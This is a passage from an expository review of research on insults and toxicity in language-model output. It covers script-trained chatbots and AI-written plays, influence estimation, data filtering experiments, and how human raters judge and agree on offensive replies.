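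Mathewson and Mirowski compared the sentiment of 2,248 lines from the chatbot, meaning how positive or negative the wording is, with that of 1,675 lines from two published plays and of lines that people typed or spoke during shows. The lines that people typed for the actors were slightly more positive than those from the chatbot or the plays. Mathewson and Mirowski think this is because improvisers learn to accept and build on each other's ideas. This comparison was the closest they came to measuring insults, but sentiment is a poor guide to insults because a line such as "My husband is dead" is negative without being insulting.

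#### Keeping only family films

A more drastic solution is to remove offensive dialogue before training. In *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue*, Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2017) tried this for Alana, their entry in Amazon's first competition for chatbots that converse with the public. They first filtered film subtitles for profanity, as the rules required, but concluded that profanity often depends on context, which a word list can't capture. So they kept only subtitles from films rated suitable for everyone, "G" in the United States or "U" in Britain.

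Filtering scripts by age rating is an imprecise way to remove insults. A rating applies to a whole film, so excluding a violent thriller also removes two hours of mostly harmless conversation. The villain of a children's film, however, can call someone a spineless toad without affecting the film's rating. The filter is therefore likely to remove swearing and sexual insults much more reliably than insults in general.

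The team also removed replies that contained names, because these made no sense outside the film. They were left with much less data, too little to make a model that writes its own replies practical. The bots based on these subtitles never became part of the final system, so its users' reactions can't be used to judge whether the filter worked.

Papaioannou and colleagues had trouble with Twitter conversations as well as film dialogue. They found that a model trained on the Twitter data gave replies that were interesting and mostly grammatical but "often offensive" and political. They replaced that data with about 21,000 short Reddit exchanges, limited to small talk and cleaned of profanity. They don't give an offence rate for any of these sources, so we can't tell whether film dialogue was more offensive than Twitter.

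### Plays by models that learned mostly from the web

In the two best-documented theatre projects, the model had learned mainly from text other than scripts, so these projects are limited evidence of what scripts contribute.

A language model wrote about 90% of the script of *AI: When a Robot Writes a Play*, which opened in Prague in 2021. In *Five Years after the First Theatre Play Generated by GPT-2*, Rosa mentions that some reviewers noticed common human biases and stereotypes in the play. He also recalls that the team trained mainly on film scripts, because there were many more of them than plays, and that this made the results too much like films.

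*THEaiTRE 1.0* (Rosa, Musil and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, generated the first play without any further training. The team gave it the beginning of a scene in script format, and it usually continued in the same format. *THEaiTRobot* (2022) confirms that only the second version of the tool used models with additional training on specially collected data. Reviewers had seen the first play, so its stereotypes are evidence about web text and the openings that people wrote, not about the film scripts.

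A dramaturg, who advises a theatre on its scripts, wrote the setting and first lines of each scene, and some of the play's sexual and violent content came from these openings. In one of them, a sex worker tries to seduce the robot. *Performing the Post-Anthropocene* (2023), a study of the production, calls the play erotic at times and notes that reviewers occasionally discussed its sexual and violent themes.

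The team published an annotated script that marks where people wrote or changed the text, so the play is unusually useful for separating new insults from repeated ones.

#### Dramatron

In *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) tested a system called Dramatron with 15 theatre and film professionals. The user supplies a log line, and a language model writes a title, characters, a plot, location descriptions and finally the dialogue. The user can edit or regenerate the text at any stage.

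Many of the professionals noticed gender bias or ageism in Dramatron's scripts. One said that "lots of the content" was "misogynistic and patriarchal", and that a female character was always upset and didn't want anything, unlike the men. Others noted that both protagonists were male and all the supporting characters female, or that the female lead was defined only by her relationships. These complaints are about stereotypes, which a script can contain without any insults, so the interviews don't show how often Dramatron wrote insults.

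They also reveal little about script data. The underlying model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, was trained on web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia. The books and web pages probably include some plays, but Mirowski and colleagues did not train the model on a collection of scripts.

Part of the bias could have come from the context instead. Dramatron's hidden instructions included worked examples, and for most participants these came from *Medea*, the Greek tragedy about a woman who takes revenge on the husband who abandoned her. The participant who called the content misogynistic was using that version. However, the participant who complained about the female lead was using examples from science fiction, so *Medea* can't explain both complaints. The interviews produced only a handful of comments, and each script had a different log line, so they don't show how much the examples contributed.

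### Tracing an insult to its source

Suppose a model writes "You're a drunken leech" for Tom. To find out where the model got the phrase, a researcher needs its training data and a way to connect that data to the output. Researchers use two main approaches to answer different questions about this connection.

#### Searching for the words

Elazar and colleagues built a search engine for several open corpora that finds documents containing an exact string of words. A longer match is stronger evidence that a model copied the text. If a model writes a 50-word tirade and the same 50 words are in its training data, it almost certainly reproduced them. If "drunken leech" appears in 40 documents, the model may have learned the phrase from one of them, or it may have combined two words it learned separately.

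The number of matches can also overstate how many different pages contain the text. About half the documents in RedPajama have an exact duplicate in the corpus, so 40 matches might all be copies of one page.

Finding no match is only limited evidence that an insult is absent from the training data, because the search misses paraphrases and can miss copies with small differences in formatting. One of the corpora that Elazar and colleagues examined is a cleaned version of another, but they found no document with exactly the same text in both, because the two format the papers differently. If a search for "drunken leech" finds nothing, the model may still have been trained on "drunken, bloated leech" or the same insult broken across two lines of subtitles.

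#### Estimating influence

To test whether a document made the model more likely to write "drunken leech", a researcher could in principle remove the document, retrain the model and see whether the phrase became less probable. Doing this for millions of documents is impractical, so influence estimates use the model's gradients to approximate the result.

The gradient g of a text is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that text more probable. If a training document z pushed the parameters in the same direction that makes the output y more probable in context c, removing z should make y less probable. With n training documents of equal weight, the estimated fall in the logarithm of y's probability is

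influence of z on y ≈ (1/n) × g(y | c)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

H measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, so H⁻¹ reduces the effect of a push on the parameters in directions where moving them would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data.

In a toy model with two parameters, where we ignore H and n, moving the parameters in the direction (2, 1) makes "drunken leech" more probable in Tom's line. A film quarrel in which nobody says "leech" has the gradient (3, 1), and a medical page about leeches and alcohol has the gradient (−1, 2).

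| Document | Calculation | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Film quarrel | 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 | 7 |
| Medical page | 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 | 0 |

The model learned from the quarrel how angry people answer each other, which made the insult more probable, but an exact search for the insult would never have found the quarrel. The medical page might contain the words "drunken leech" without having affected this line.

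These scores are estimates and can be inaccurate for large models. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing a document changes the parameters only slightly. H is too large to compute exactly for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it. An insult is also hard to trace because thousands of quarrels may each have contributed a little to it. Removing one would change almost nothing even if removing all of them would change a great deal, and the individual scores may not add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Researchers can check the estimates by training models on corpora with and without the suspected documents.

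#### Separating scripts from the web

Even a good influence estimate would not neatly divide insults into those from scripts and those from web pages, because people quote films in reviews, on fan sites and in forum arguments. If "drunken leech" were a famous line from a film, it might occur once in a subtitle collection and a thousand times on the web. A model trained without the subtitles could still learn the insult from the web quotations.

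## Does changing the training data change the insults?

Researchers have both raised and lowered the rate at which models write toxic text by changing the training text. Cleaner text lowers the rate after both harmless and hostile prompts, but toxic output did not disappear in any of these experiments. Including some very toxic text may even help, because post-training then seems to work better. Nearly all of this evidence concerns toxicity scores and web pages, so it is only indirect evidence about insults and hardly any evidence about scripts.

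### Training GPT-2 further

Gehman and colleagues made three versions of GPT-2 by training the finished model further, each time on about 150,000 documents from OpenWebText. The first was trained on documents from the least toxic 2% of the collection, which had an average toxicity score of 0.02. The second was trained on documents from the most toxic 2%, which averaged 0.59. The third was trained on a random sample in which each document began with a label marking it as toxic or non-toxic. When the researchers tested this third version, they put the non-toxic label in front of each prompt.

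The table gives toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations, with the implied rate per continuation in brackets. The rates after prompts are again minimums.

| Further training | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 (1.6%) | 0.48 (2.6%) | 0.88 (8.1%) |
| Least toxic documents | 0.09 (0.4%) | 0.23 (1.0%) | 0.59 (3.5%) |
| Most toxic documents | 0.93 (10.1%) | 0.77 (5.7%) | 0.96 (12.1%) |
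| Random documents with labels | 0.26 (1.2%) | 0.44 (2.3%) | 0.84 (7.1%) |

Extra training on the least toxic documents halved the probability of toxicity after non-toxic prompts and cut it by a third after toxic ones. Both reductions are close to 60% when converted to rates, so the training text matters even when the context is already toxic. Training on the random sample had little effect, so extra training on ordinary web pages can't explain the large changes in the other two versions.

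The version trained on toxic documents was more likely to write something toxic when it had no prompt than when it had a non-toxic prompt. A dozen tokens of ordinary prose apparently made its output more like ordinary web text.

Even after the cleaner training, GPT-2 wrote a toxic continuation for 23% of non-toxic prompts and 59% of toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised toxic text, or that toxic examples are harder to unlearn. A simpler explanation is that the cleaner training set was too small, since its 150,000 documents were only about 2% of the number GPT-2 originally trained on. Many of the non-toxic prompts are also the first halves of toxic sentences, and a model that predicts web text well will finish some of them with an insult.

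The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. Perspective API both selected the documents and scored the continuations, so GPT-2 may partly have learned to avoid whatever that classifier flags. The least toxic pages probably also cover different subjects from the rest. Software manuals, for example, contain few insults, and a model trained on thousands of them may write fewer insults simply because it writes about software.

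### Filtering before training

Further training leaves open what would have happened if the model had never seen the toxic pages. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, trained small models from scratch to find out. They took a billion tokens from OpenWebText and made two filtered versions. One left out every example with a word from a list of banned words. The other left out every example that Detoxify, an openly available toxicity classifier, scored above 0.25. Clean text replaced whatever a filter removed, so all the models trained on the same amount. These are the results for a version of Pythia with 1 billion parameters:

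| Training text | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.848 | 0.335 |
| No listed words | 0.637 | 0.260 |
| No examples above 0.25 | 0.513 | 0.201 |

This is the clearest evidence that toxic web text is a cause of toxic output, because the models differed only in their training data. The Detoxify filter lowered toxicity probability by 40% after both types of prompt, and by 40 to 46% in three other models. Models trained on filtered data predicted ordinary web text about as well as those trained on unfiltered data.

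Using a word list to remove pages from the training data had a larger effect than when Gehman and colleagues used one to block words in GPT-2's output. The experiments used different models and lists, but the difference makes sense because a page with a listed swear word often contains other abuse too, and removing the page removes all of it.

Much toxicity survived the filtering. Some insults will have passed the filter inside long, civil texts, and classifiers also miss veiled abuse. Coalson and colleagues scored the same continuations with a classifier for implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping, and found that the Detoxify filter had lowered toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts by only 21%, from 0.351 to 0.277. As in the GPT-2 experiment, the main result also comes from using one classifier for both filtering and scoring, which favors the filter. The researchers did this deliberately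 to give the filter its best chance.

#### Removing the most influential examples

Coalson and colleagues also tested influence estimates. They estimated how much each training example had contributed to a large set of toxic continuations, removed the examples with the highest estimates and retrained a model with 160 million parameters. Removing up to a tenth of the examples lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but made the model much less fluent. The Detoxify filter had done better on the same model with almost no loss of fluency.

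The researchers found that the documents scored as influential were often full of punctuation and common words like "the". A high influence score therefore doesn't show that a document taught the model to insult people or was the source of an insult like "drunken leech".

They got much better results after changing the method. They subtracted each example's influence on harmless continuations, scored individual tokens instead of whole documents, and selected about 2% of all tokens. Then they left these tokens in the training text but reversed their effect:

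loss = −Σ log p(other tokens) + Σ log p(selected tokens)

Training lowers this total. If "spineless" and "toad" are the selected tokens in Ada's line, training makes "spineless toad" less probable and "you sold the house" more probable.

Toxicity probability in the 1-billion-parameter model fell to 0.101 after toxic prompts and 0.029 after non-toxic ones, but perplexity worsened from 18.7 to 22.2. Perplexity measures uncertainty in predicting the next token, and a value of 22 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 22 equally likely tokens.

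A model trained this way was trained on insults and learned to avoid them, so its low toxicity doesn't show what happens when the training data contains no insults. When Coalson and colleagues shifted the model's last layer away from the direction associated with toxic prompts, toxicity probability rose to 1.0, so the model evidently still had the toxic words. This result makes it doubtful that the model has no toxic representations, as they argue.

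### Rewriting toxic text

Deleting a toxic passage from the training data also removes its other content. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried rewriting instead. One language model rewrote a collection of hate speech, and a smaller one was trained on the original hate speech. At each step, the method suppressed the tokens that the smaller model favoured most compared with the rewriting model by lowering their scores. A program then chose among several drafts for low toxicity and closeness to the original meaning.

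Further training on the rewritten text lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability from 0.54 to 0.18 on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. Training on text rewritten by instruction alone, without the second model, lowered it only to 0.48. However, the fall to 0.18 came with much less varied output, as the share of distinct three-word sequences dropped from 0.46 to 0.22. Part of the improvement may come from the model repeating a narrow range of safe phrases.

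*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares deleting toxic or hateful sentences with rewriting them in a small corpus, where they made up 3.39% of sentences. Deletion reduced the model's social bias considerably, while rewriting had a surprisingly small effect. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences did not reduce bias as much, so the smaller corpus alone does not explain the reduction. However, the study measured bias rather than insults, and a model could produce fewer stereotypes but insult people just as often.

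Developers can also build preferences into pretraining. Korbak and colleagues did this in 2023 with models of about 100 million parameters and got lower toxicity scores than from fine-tuning (further training after pretraining), according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026).

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue against removing as much toxic text as possible from the training data of models that will go through post-training, though the results so far suggest doing so. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0 to 25% of the training text, depending on the version.

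Before any treatment, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose from 0 to 20%. The researchers then tried several treatments, including direct preference optimization (DPO), steering, and, most simply, an instruction to be respectful. Steering finds the direction in the output of 30 attention heads that best separates toxic from harmless text, then shifts that output away from toxicity while the model writes.

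The table compares the model trained with no 4chan text to the one trained with 10%. Toxicity is on a scale from 0 to 100, and RTP stands for RealToxicityPrompts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, 0% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
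| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the model trained without it, but after any of the treatments it was less toxic. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan text.

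#### Why it might work

Li and colleagues' explanation is about how a model stores concepts. A model represents more features of text than it has dimensions to store them in, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for politics. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units along the politics direction, which makes its writing about politics worse. If the overlap is 0.1, the same push does little harm.

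The first test used a tiny transformer with 12 features and four dimensions. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, and adding more examples of that group lowered it. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text should have a representation of toxicity that is poorly separated from its other features.

Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head in Olmo-1B to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. The classifiers were more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text, but the average gain was only about 1 percentage point. They considered the most accurate heads more important, since steering uses only those, and the 4chan model had more heads with high accuracy. They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 11 were toxic words in the 4chan model, compared with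 about 6 in the other.

#### How far to trust it

Some of the advantage in the table disappears when we compare models with similar losses. Strong steering raised the loss much more in the model with 4chan text, to 3.23, so it is fairer to compare medium steering of that model (loss 2.85) with strong steering of the cleaner one (2.88). The model with 4chan text is then still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing, because toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell by more than half with almost no difference in loss. DPO is also closer to the way developers turn base models into assistants.

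The experiment didn't include a model trained with the same amount of polite forum posts, so 4chan's conversational style might account for some of the benefit. Elazar and colleagues' audit also found toxic text in C4, so the experiment compared training data containing a little toxic text with training data containing a lot.

The experiment was also small, with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens and two runs for each mixture. Li and colleagues chose the 10% share after seeing the test results, and they advise developers to find their own figure by experiment. The 10% share is therefore not a reliable guide for large models.

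The two studies don't contradict each other, because Coalson and colleagues did not apply DPO to their filtered models. They found that filtering made base models less toxic, while the other study found that toxic text made post-training more effective. A developer who releases a base model and one who releases only an assistant could reasonably make opposite choices about filtering.

### Filtering studies that measured something else

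Several recent studies look relevant to this dispute but did not measure insults, or even toxicity.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Removed text related to biological threats | Dangerous knowledge |
| Rathi and Radford | Removed medical tokens | Medical knowledge |
| Sam and colleagues | Timing of safety-related text | Compliance with harmful requests |
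| Mohri and colleagues | Quality filters on web pages | Prediction of text, benchmark scores |

Filtering training data works very well for keeping knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats lacked that knowledge and were hard to teach it through further training. The paper speculates that toxicity is a tendency that needs no precise knowledge, which would explain why filtering is less durable against it. This fits insults well. A model needs specific facts to work out a laboratory procedure, but it could form an insult from words like "spineless" and "toad", which also occur in books about animals.

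Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered out, the fraction was about 1/30. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused about twice as often as an unfiltered one.

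The filtered model was easier to control here, but this need not contradict Li and colleagues. Rathi and Radford explain that a model that has never seen medical words only has to detect unfamiliar words in a question, whereas toxic text consists mostly of familiar words, so the model has to recognise how someone is using them. Their success with medicine is therefore no reason to expect the same with insults.

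Sam and colleagues' results are broadly closer to Li and colleagues'. Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced safety-related text, such as harmful passages rewritten with warnings and examples of refusals. Under ordinary sampling, the base models trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests most often. The safest models were those given the safety-related text starting after 20% or 60% of training. But a model could easily refuse to help with a crime and still produce insults, or the reverse.

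Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make the broadest case against filtering in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. In their experiments, large enough models did better when trained for long enough on unfiltered web pages than on any of five filtered versions. They project that the same would hold for a 240-trillion-token collection at around 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run in the estimates they cite.

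Mohri and colleagues judged models by how well they predicted text and answered test questions, and did not measure toxicity. The filters they tested one at a time select for English, low repetition and common function words. If developers took the advice and stopped filtering altogether, more insulting pages would enter the training text. The experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that this would make the base models more toxic.

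### What filters remove besides insults

A filter that removes insults also removes text that only looks insulting. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on web sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. Two filters were classifiers and two were word lists. One list contained slurs, and the other, which the developers of C4 had used, contained mostly sexual vocabulary.

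The list of sexual vocabulary had the clearest bias. It flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women, 47.3% of those that mentioned men, and 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans.

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are much higher than the share of all sentences about each group that the list would remove. If, to use invented totals, the filters flagged 100 of 1,000 sentences about women and 200 of 1,000 about men, the list would remove about 61 sentences about women and 95 about men. It would remove more sentences about men even though the percentage for women is higher. The audit shows which flagged sentences the list tends to catch, but not how much text about each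 group a developer would lose.

The filters also gave different results. The list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people (3.5% and 5.7%). One classifier flagged 8.1% of the sentences about Central Americans, and the other flagged 0.4%. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, but their numbers support this mainly for the list of sexual vocabulary. A developer can avoid some of the damage by choosing a different filter.

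Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. One sentence they would have kept, which automatic systems had flagged, praises the characters in a story, among them a drag queen probably based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions, but two people are too few to settle what counts as harmful, and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The true share of needless removals could be well below 88.5%.

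Filtering can also affect text written by minorities, not just text about them, because toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to African American English. Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering with Perspective API could remove writing by African American authors, and that models might then work less well for users who aren't white. Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so their audit doesn't show how much worse such a model would work for these users, if at all.

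### The web's part in new insults

The filtering experiments show that toxic web pages cause a good part of the toxic text that small base models write after harmless prompts, where an insult is usually new. The web's full share is larger than the reduction of about 40% in toxicity probability, because the filter missed some toxic passages and a model can also learn the words from harmless web pages. The reduction after toxic prompts doesn't show that filtering stops a model from repeating insults, because the researchers didn't count repeated and new insults separately. A model that has learned to copy can repeat a word from its context whether or not the word was common in training.

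None of these experiments isolated the effect of scripts. That would require training otherwise identical models with and without film subtitles or plays, as Coalson and colleagues did with toxic web pages. The closest evidence is Gehman and colleagues' finding that GPT-1, which was trained on books, was more toxic than GPT-2, which was trained on web pages. But those books were novels rather than scripts, and the two models differ in more than their training text.

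## How do people flag and score insulting output?

The share of outputs that people count as insulting depends partly on how researchers set up the assessment. The same judgements can give a rate of 1% or zero, depending on how researchers combine them. The rate also changes with what raters can see, what question they answer and who they are. None of the assessments below asked raters directly whether an insult was already in the context, so none gives separate rates for repeated and new insults.

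### Three raters and 300 counselling answers

In *PsyQA*, three senior graduate students in psychology or counselling judged whether each of 300 answers carried an ethical risk and gave their reasons. The answers were to 100 questions from a Chinese mental health website, with three answers per question. One was written by a person, usually a trained volunteer or a counsellor. Another came from a small GPT-2 model trained on psychology articles and counselling answers, and the third came from a version of that model that also learned to label its sentences with counselling strategies, such as reassurance or direct guidance.

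The table shows the number of answers, out of 100 from each source, that at least one rater flagged. The number that two raters flagged, if any, is in brackets. No answer got a flag from all three.

| Who wrote the answers | Offensiveness | Inappropriate guidance | Ignoring a risk | Serious crisis | All four risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Model | 1 | 4 (1) | 2 | 3 (1) | 10 (2) |
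| Model with strategies | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The rows add up to the printed totals. At least one rater flagged 3 of the 300 answers (1%) as offensive, and a majority flagged none. Across all four risks, at least one rater flagged 24 answers (8%) and a majority flagged 2 (0.7%), assuming no answer appears in two rows.

Two of the three answers flagged as offensive came from people, even though the website reviews posts and blocks unsafe ones. Counts of 2, 1 and 0 could easily differ by chance, so they don't show that people are more offensive than the models. A count of zero is also weak evidence, because if 3% of a model's answers were offensive, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty.

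The human answers show how often such raters object to ordinary counselling. If one rater's flag is enough to count an answer as risky, the plain model (10 answers) looks about as risky as the people (9). If a majority of raters must flag it, the model looks worse, with 2 risky answers to the people's 0. The researchers used the majority rule when they described the human answers as relatively safe, but they also published the full counts, so readers can apply another rule.

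### How many raters have to agree?

To see what the two rules do when insults are rare, suppose 1% of outputs are insults. Each rater flags 80% of the insults and 2% of the harmless outputs, and the raters' errors are independent.

| Rule | Outputs flagged | Insults caught | Flagged outputs that are insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 2.8% | 80% | 29% |
| Any of three raters | 6.8% | 99% | 15% |
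| At least two of three | 1.0% | 90% | 88% |

The any-rater rule finds nearly every insult but makes them look almost seven times as common as they are. Adding raters increases the overcount, just as drawing more continuations raises a toxicity probability. The majority rule gives nearly the right rate here, and it catches more insults than a single rater does.

*SAFECONV* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) applied the any-rater rule to 160,000 short Chinese conversations between people on social media. Three raters labelled each conversation, and 16.8% of the replies counted as unsafe. The researchers had used a classifier to pick conversations that were likely to be unsafe, so this rate will be higher than in ordinary conversation. The any-rater rule will have raised it further.

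Some raters may recognise an insult that others don't know. The invented example leaves this out, because it assumes that every output has a correct label and that a rater who disagrees with it has made a mistake. Suppose a slur is familiar only to the group it targets, and one rater in five belongs to that group. With three randomly chosen raters, a majority rule will miss the slur about 90% of the time, because at least two of the three must belong to the group to catch it. For finding harmful output, it makes more sense to take a second look at anything a single rater flags. For estimating a rate, a majority rule is usually safer, as long as the researchers also publish how many outputs only one rater flagged.

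### A flag or a scale

A yes/no flag doesn't show where a rater drew the line between acceptable and offensive. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, asked raters whether a chatbot's reply was OK and, if it wasn't, to guess how many people would object. The replies came from 180 test conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, so the rates of offensive replies are much higher than in normal use. The table compares GPT-2 with Blender, the Facebook chatbot that often agreed with offensive comments from Reddit.

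| Model | OK | Under 10% would object | Under 50% would object | Most would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.4% | 8.9% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Blender | 55.0% | 18.3% | 14.4% | 12.2% |

GPT-2 has a lower rate than Blender if every objection counts (40.6%, compared with about 45%), but a higher rate if the count includes only replies that most people would object to (16.7%, compared with 12.2%). Gaps of four or five percentage points could be due to chance with 180 conversations, but the example shows how the choice of threshold can reverse a ranking.

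The same person may also give different answers to "Does this offend you?" and "Would this offend most people?" Xu and colleagues asked raters to predict other people's reactions, which raters can do without being offended themselves.

#### When the lines contain no slurs

Average ratings are harder to interpret than they look. For example, in *Estimating Subjective Crowd-Evaluations as an Additional Objective to Improve Natural Language Generation*, five crowd workers rated how offensive each line of game dialogue was from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged their scores. Lines from all six models averaged higher than the human-written lines, which averaged 1.9. The two versions of the least offensive model averaged 2.4 and 2.5.

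These are the lines mentioned earlier, in which a manual review found no slurs. The line that raters found most offensive began "I hope this game will be your last", which the researchers thought a player could take as a threat. Most of the others only belittled the player.

A search for slurs misses threats and belittling remarks that use everyday vocabulary, like "I know where you live" or "you're not even trying". A single offensiveness scale can pick up both but doesn't distinguish them, and only the belittling remarks are insults. To count insults, researchers have to score threats separately.

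The difference between 1.9 and 2.4 is also less informative than it seems. One of the human-written lines, "I've got to go. Goodbye.", scored 1.6. A model's "You did so well, you did so so well!" scored 2.2, perhaps because some raters heard sarcasm. Careless answers may also have raised the scores. The researchers removed workers who kept giving the same answer, but they acknowledge that this misses careless workers who vary their answers. Someone who picks numbers at random averages 3, so one such rater among five would raise a harmless line's score from 1 to 1.4 on average.

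The human lines were scored in an earlier round, so a change in the pool of raters could explain part of the gap. The raters also knew that the speaker was a robot. The researchers think this affected how typical the lines seemed, and it could have affected the offensiveness scores too. A count of lines that most raters scored 4 or 5 would be easier to interpret than an average, and the published ratings would be a good starting point for that count.

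### What raters can see

Seeing the context rarely changes whether raters label a comment as toxic. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes an experiment by Pavlopoulos and colleagues with 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Only 5% of the labels changed when raters also saw the page title and the previous comment, mostly from non-toxic to toxic.

Context can also make a text look less toxic. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, first alone and then with a comment before and after. A language model wrote two sets of surrounding comments for each post, one harmful and one benign. On balance, context led raters to label more posts about Muslims, women and Black people as toxic, and fewer posts about the other five groups. Because the comments were designed to be harmful or benign, the size of these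 shifts is weak evidence about real conversations.

Raters still need to see the context, even though its average effect is small. Replies that are offensive only in context, such as "I think so" after a racist remark, may be a small share of all replies, but raters who see only the reply will miss them. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that context is part of what researchers should measure, rather than a clue to some fixed property of the text. That is true at least of repeated insults, which exist only in relation to a context.

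#### Two questions about every reply

To separate repeated insults from new ones, raters need to see the context and judge whether the reply contains an insult and whether its wording already appeared in the context. Here are four possible replies to Ada's "You spineless toad, you sold the house."

| Tom's reply | Is there an insult? | Was the wording already there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're the spineless toad, Ada." | Yes | Yes | Repeated insult |
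| "And you're a drunken leech." | Yes | No | New insult |
| "Don't call me a spineless toad." | No | Yes | No insult |
| "I had to. The bank rang every day." | No | No | No insult |

Neither question is enough alone. The toad and the leech get the same answer to the first question, and Tom's protest and his retaliation get the same answer to the second. A single combined question, such as "Does the reply contain a new insult?", gets a "no" for three of the four replies, which groups a repeated insult with two harmless lines.

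The order in which raters see the reply and its context also matters, because a rater who has read Ada's line can no longer judge the reply without it. Assessing the reply alone first, as in the two-step check by Sun and colleagues, gives one rate for replies that look offensive by themselves and another for replies that are offensive in the conversation.

Raters can leave part of the second question to a program if they mark the insulting words. Zhang and colleagues asked their raters to do this and to label the first message and the reply separately. In "You are a fool. There is no need to go to war", the raters would mark only "fool", and a program could then search for that word in the earlier message. The search works less well for contextual offences, for which the raters usually marked an entire sentence or clause.

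### Agreement that isn't due to chance

When insults are rare, two raters who say "no insult" to almost everything will agree almost all the time. A chance-corrected statistic measures how much they agree beyond that. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Suppose two raters each read 1,000 replies and flag 20 of them:

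| | Rater B: insult | Rater B: no insult |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: insult | 5 | 15 |
| Rater A: no insult | 15 | 965 |

They agree on 970 replies, or 97%. By chance, both would flag a reply with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and both would pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. The expected agreement is therefore 0.9608, and

κ = (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.23.

Kappa is low because, as the table shows, the raters agreed on only 5 of the 35 replies that either of them flagged. If rater B had flagged nothing, raw agreement would have risen to 98% and kappa would have fallen to 0.

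The offensiveness flags in PsyQA are a real example. With three raters, the same formula applies, with agreement averaged over pairs of raters (Fleiss' kappa). The 300 answers give 900 pairs of judgements, and each of the three flagged answers accounts for two disagreements, so the raters agree on 894 of the 900 pairs, or 99.3%. The agreement expected by chance is also about 99.3%, so kappa is about −0.003. For all four risks together, kappa is about 0.05.

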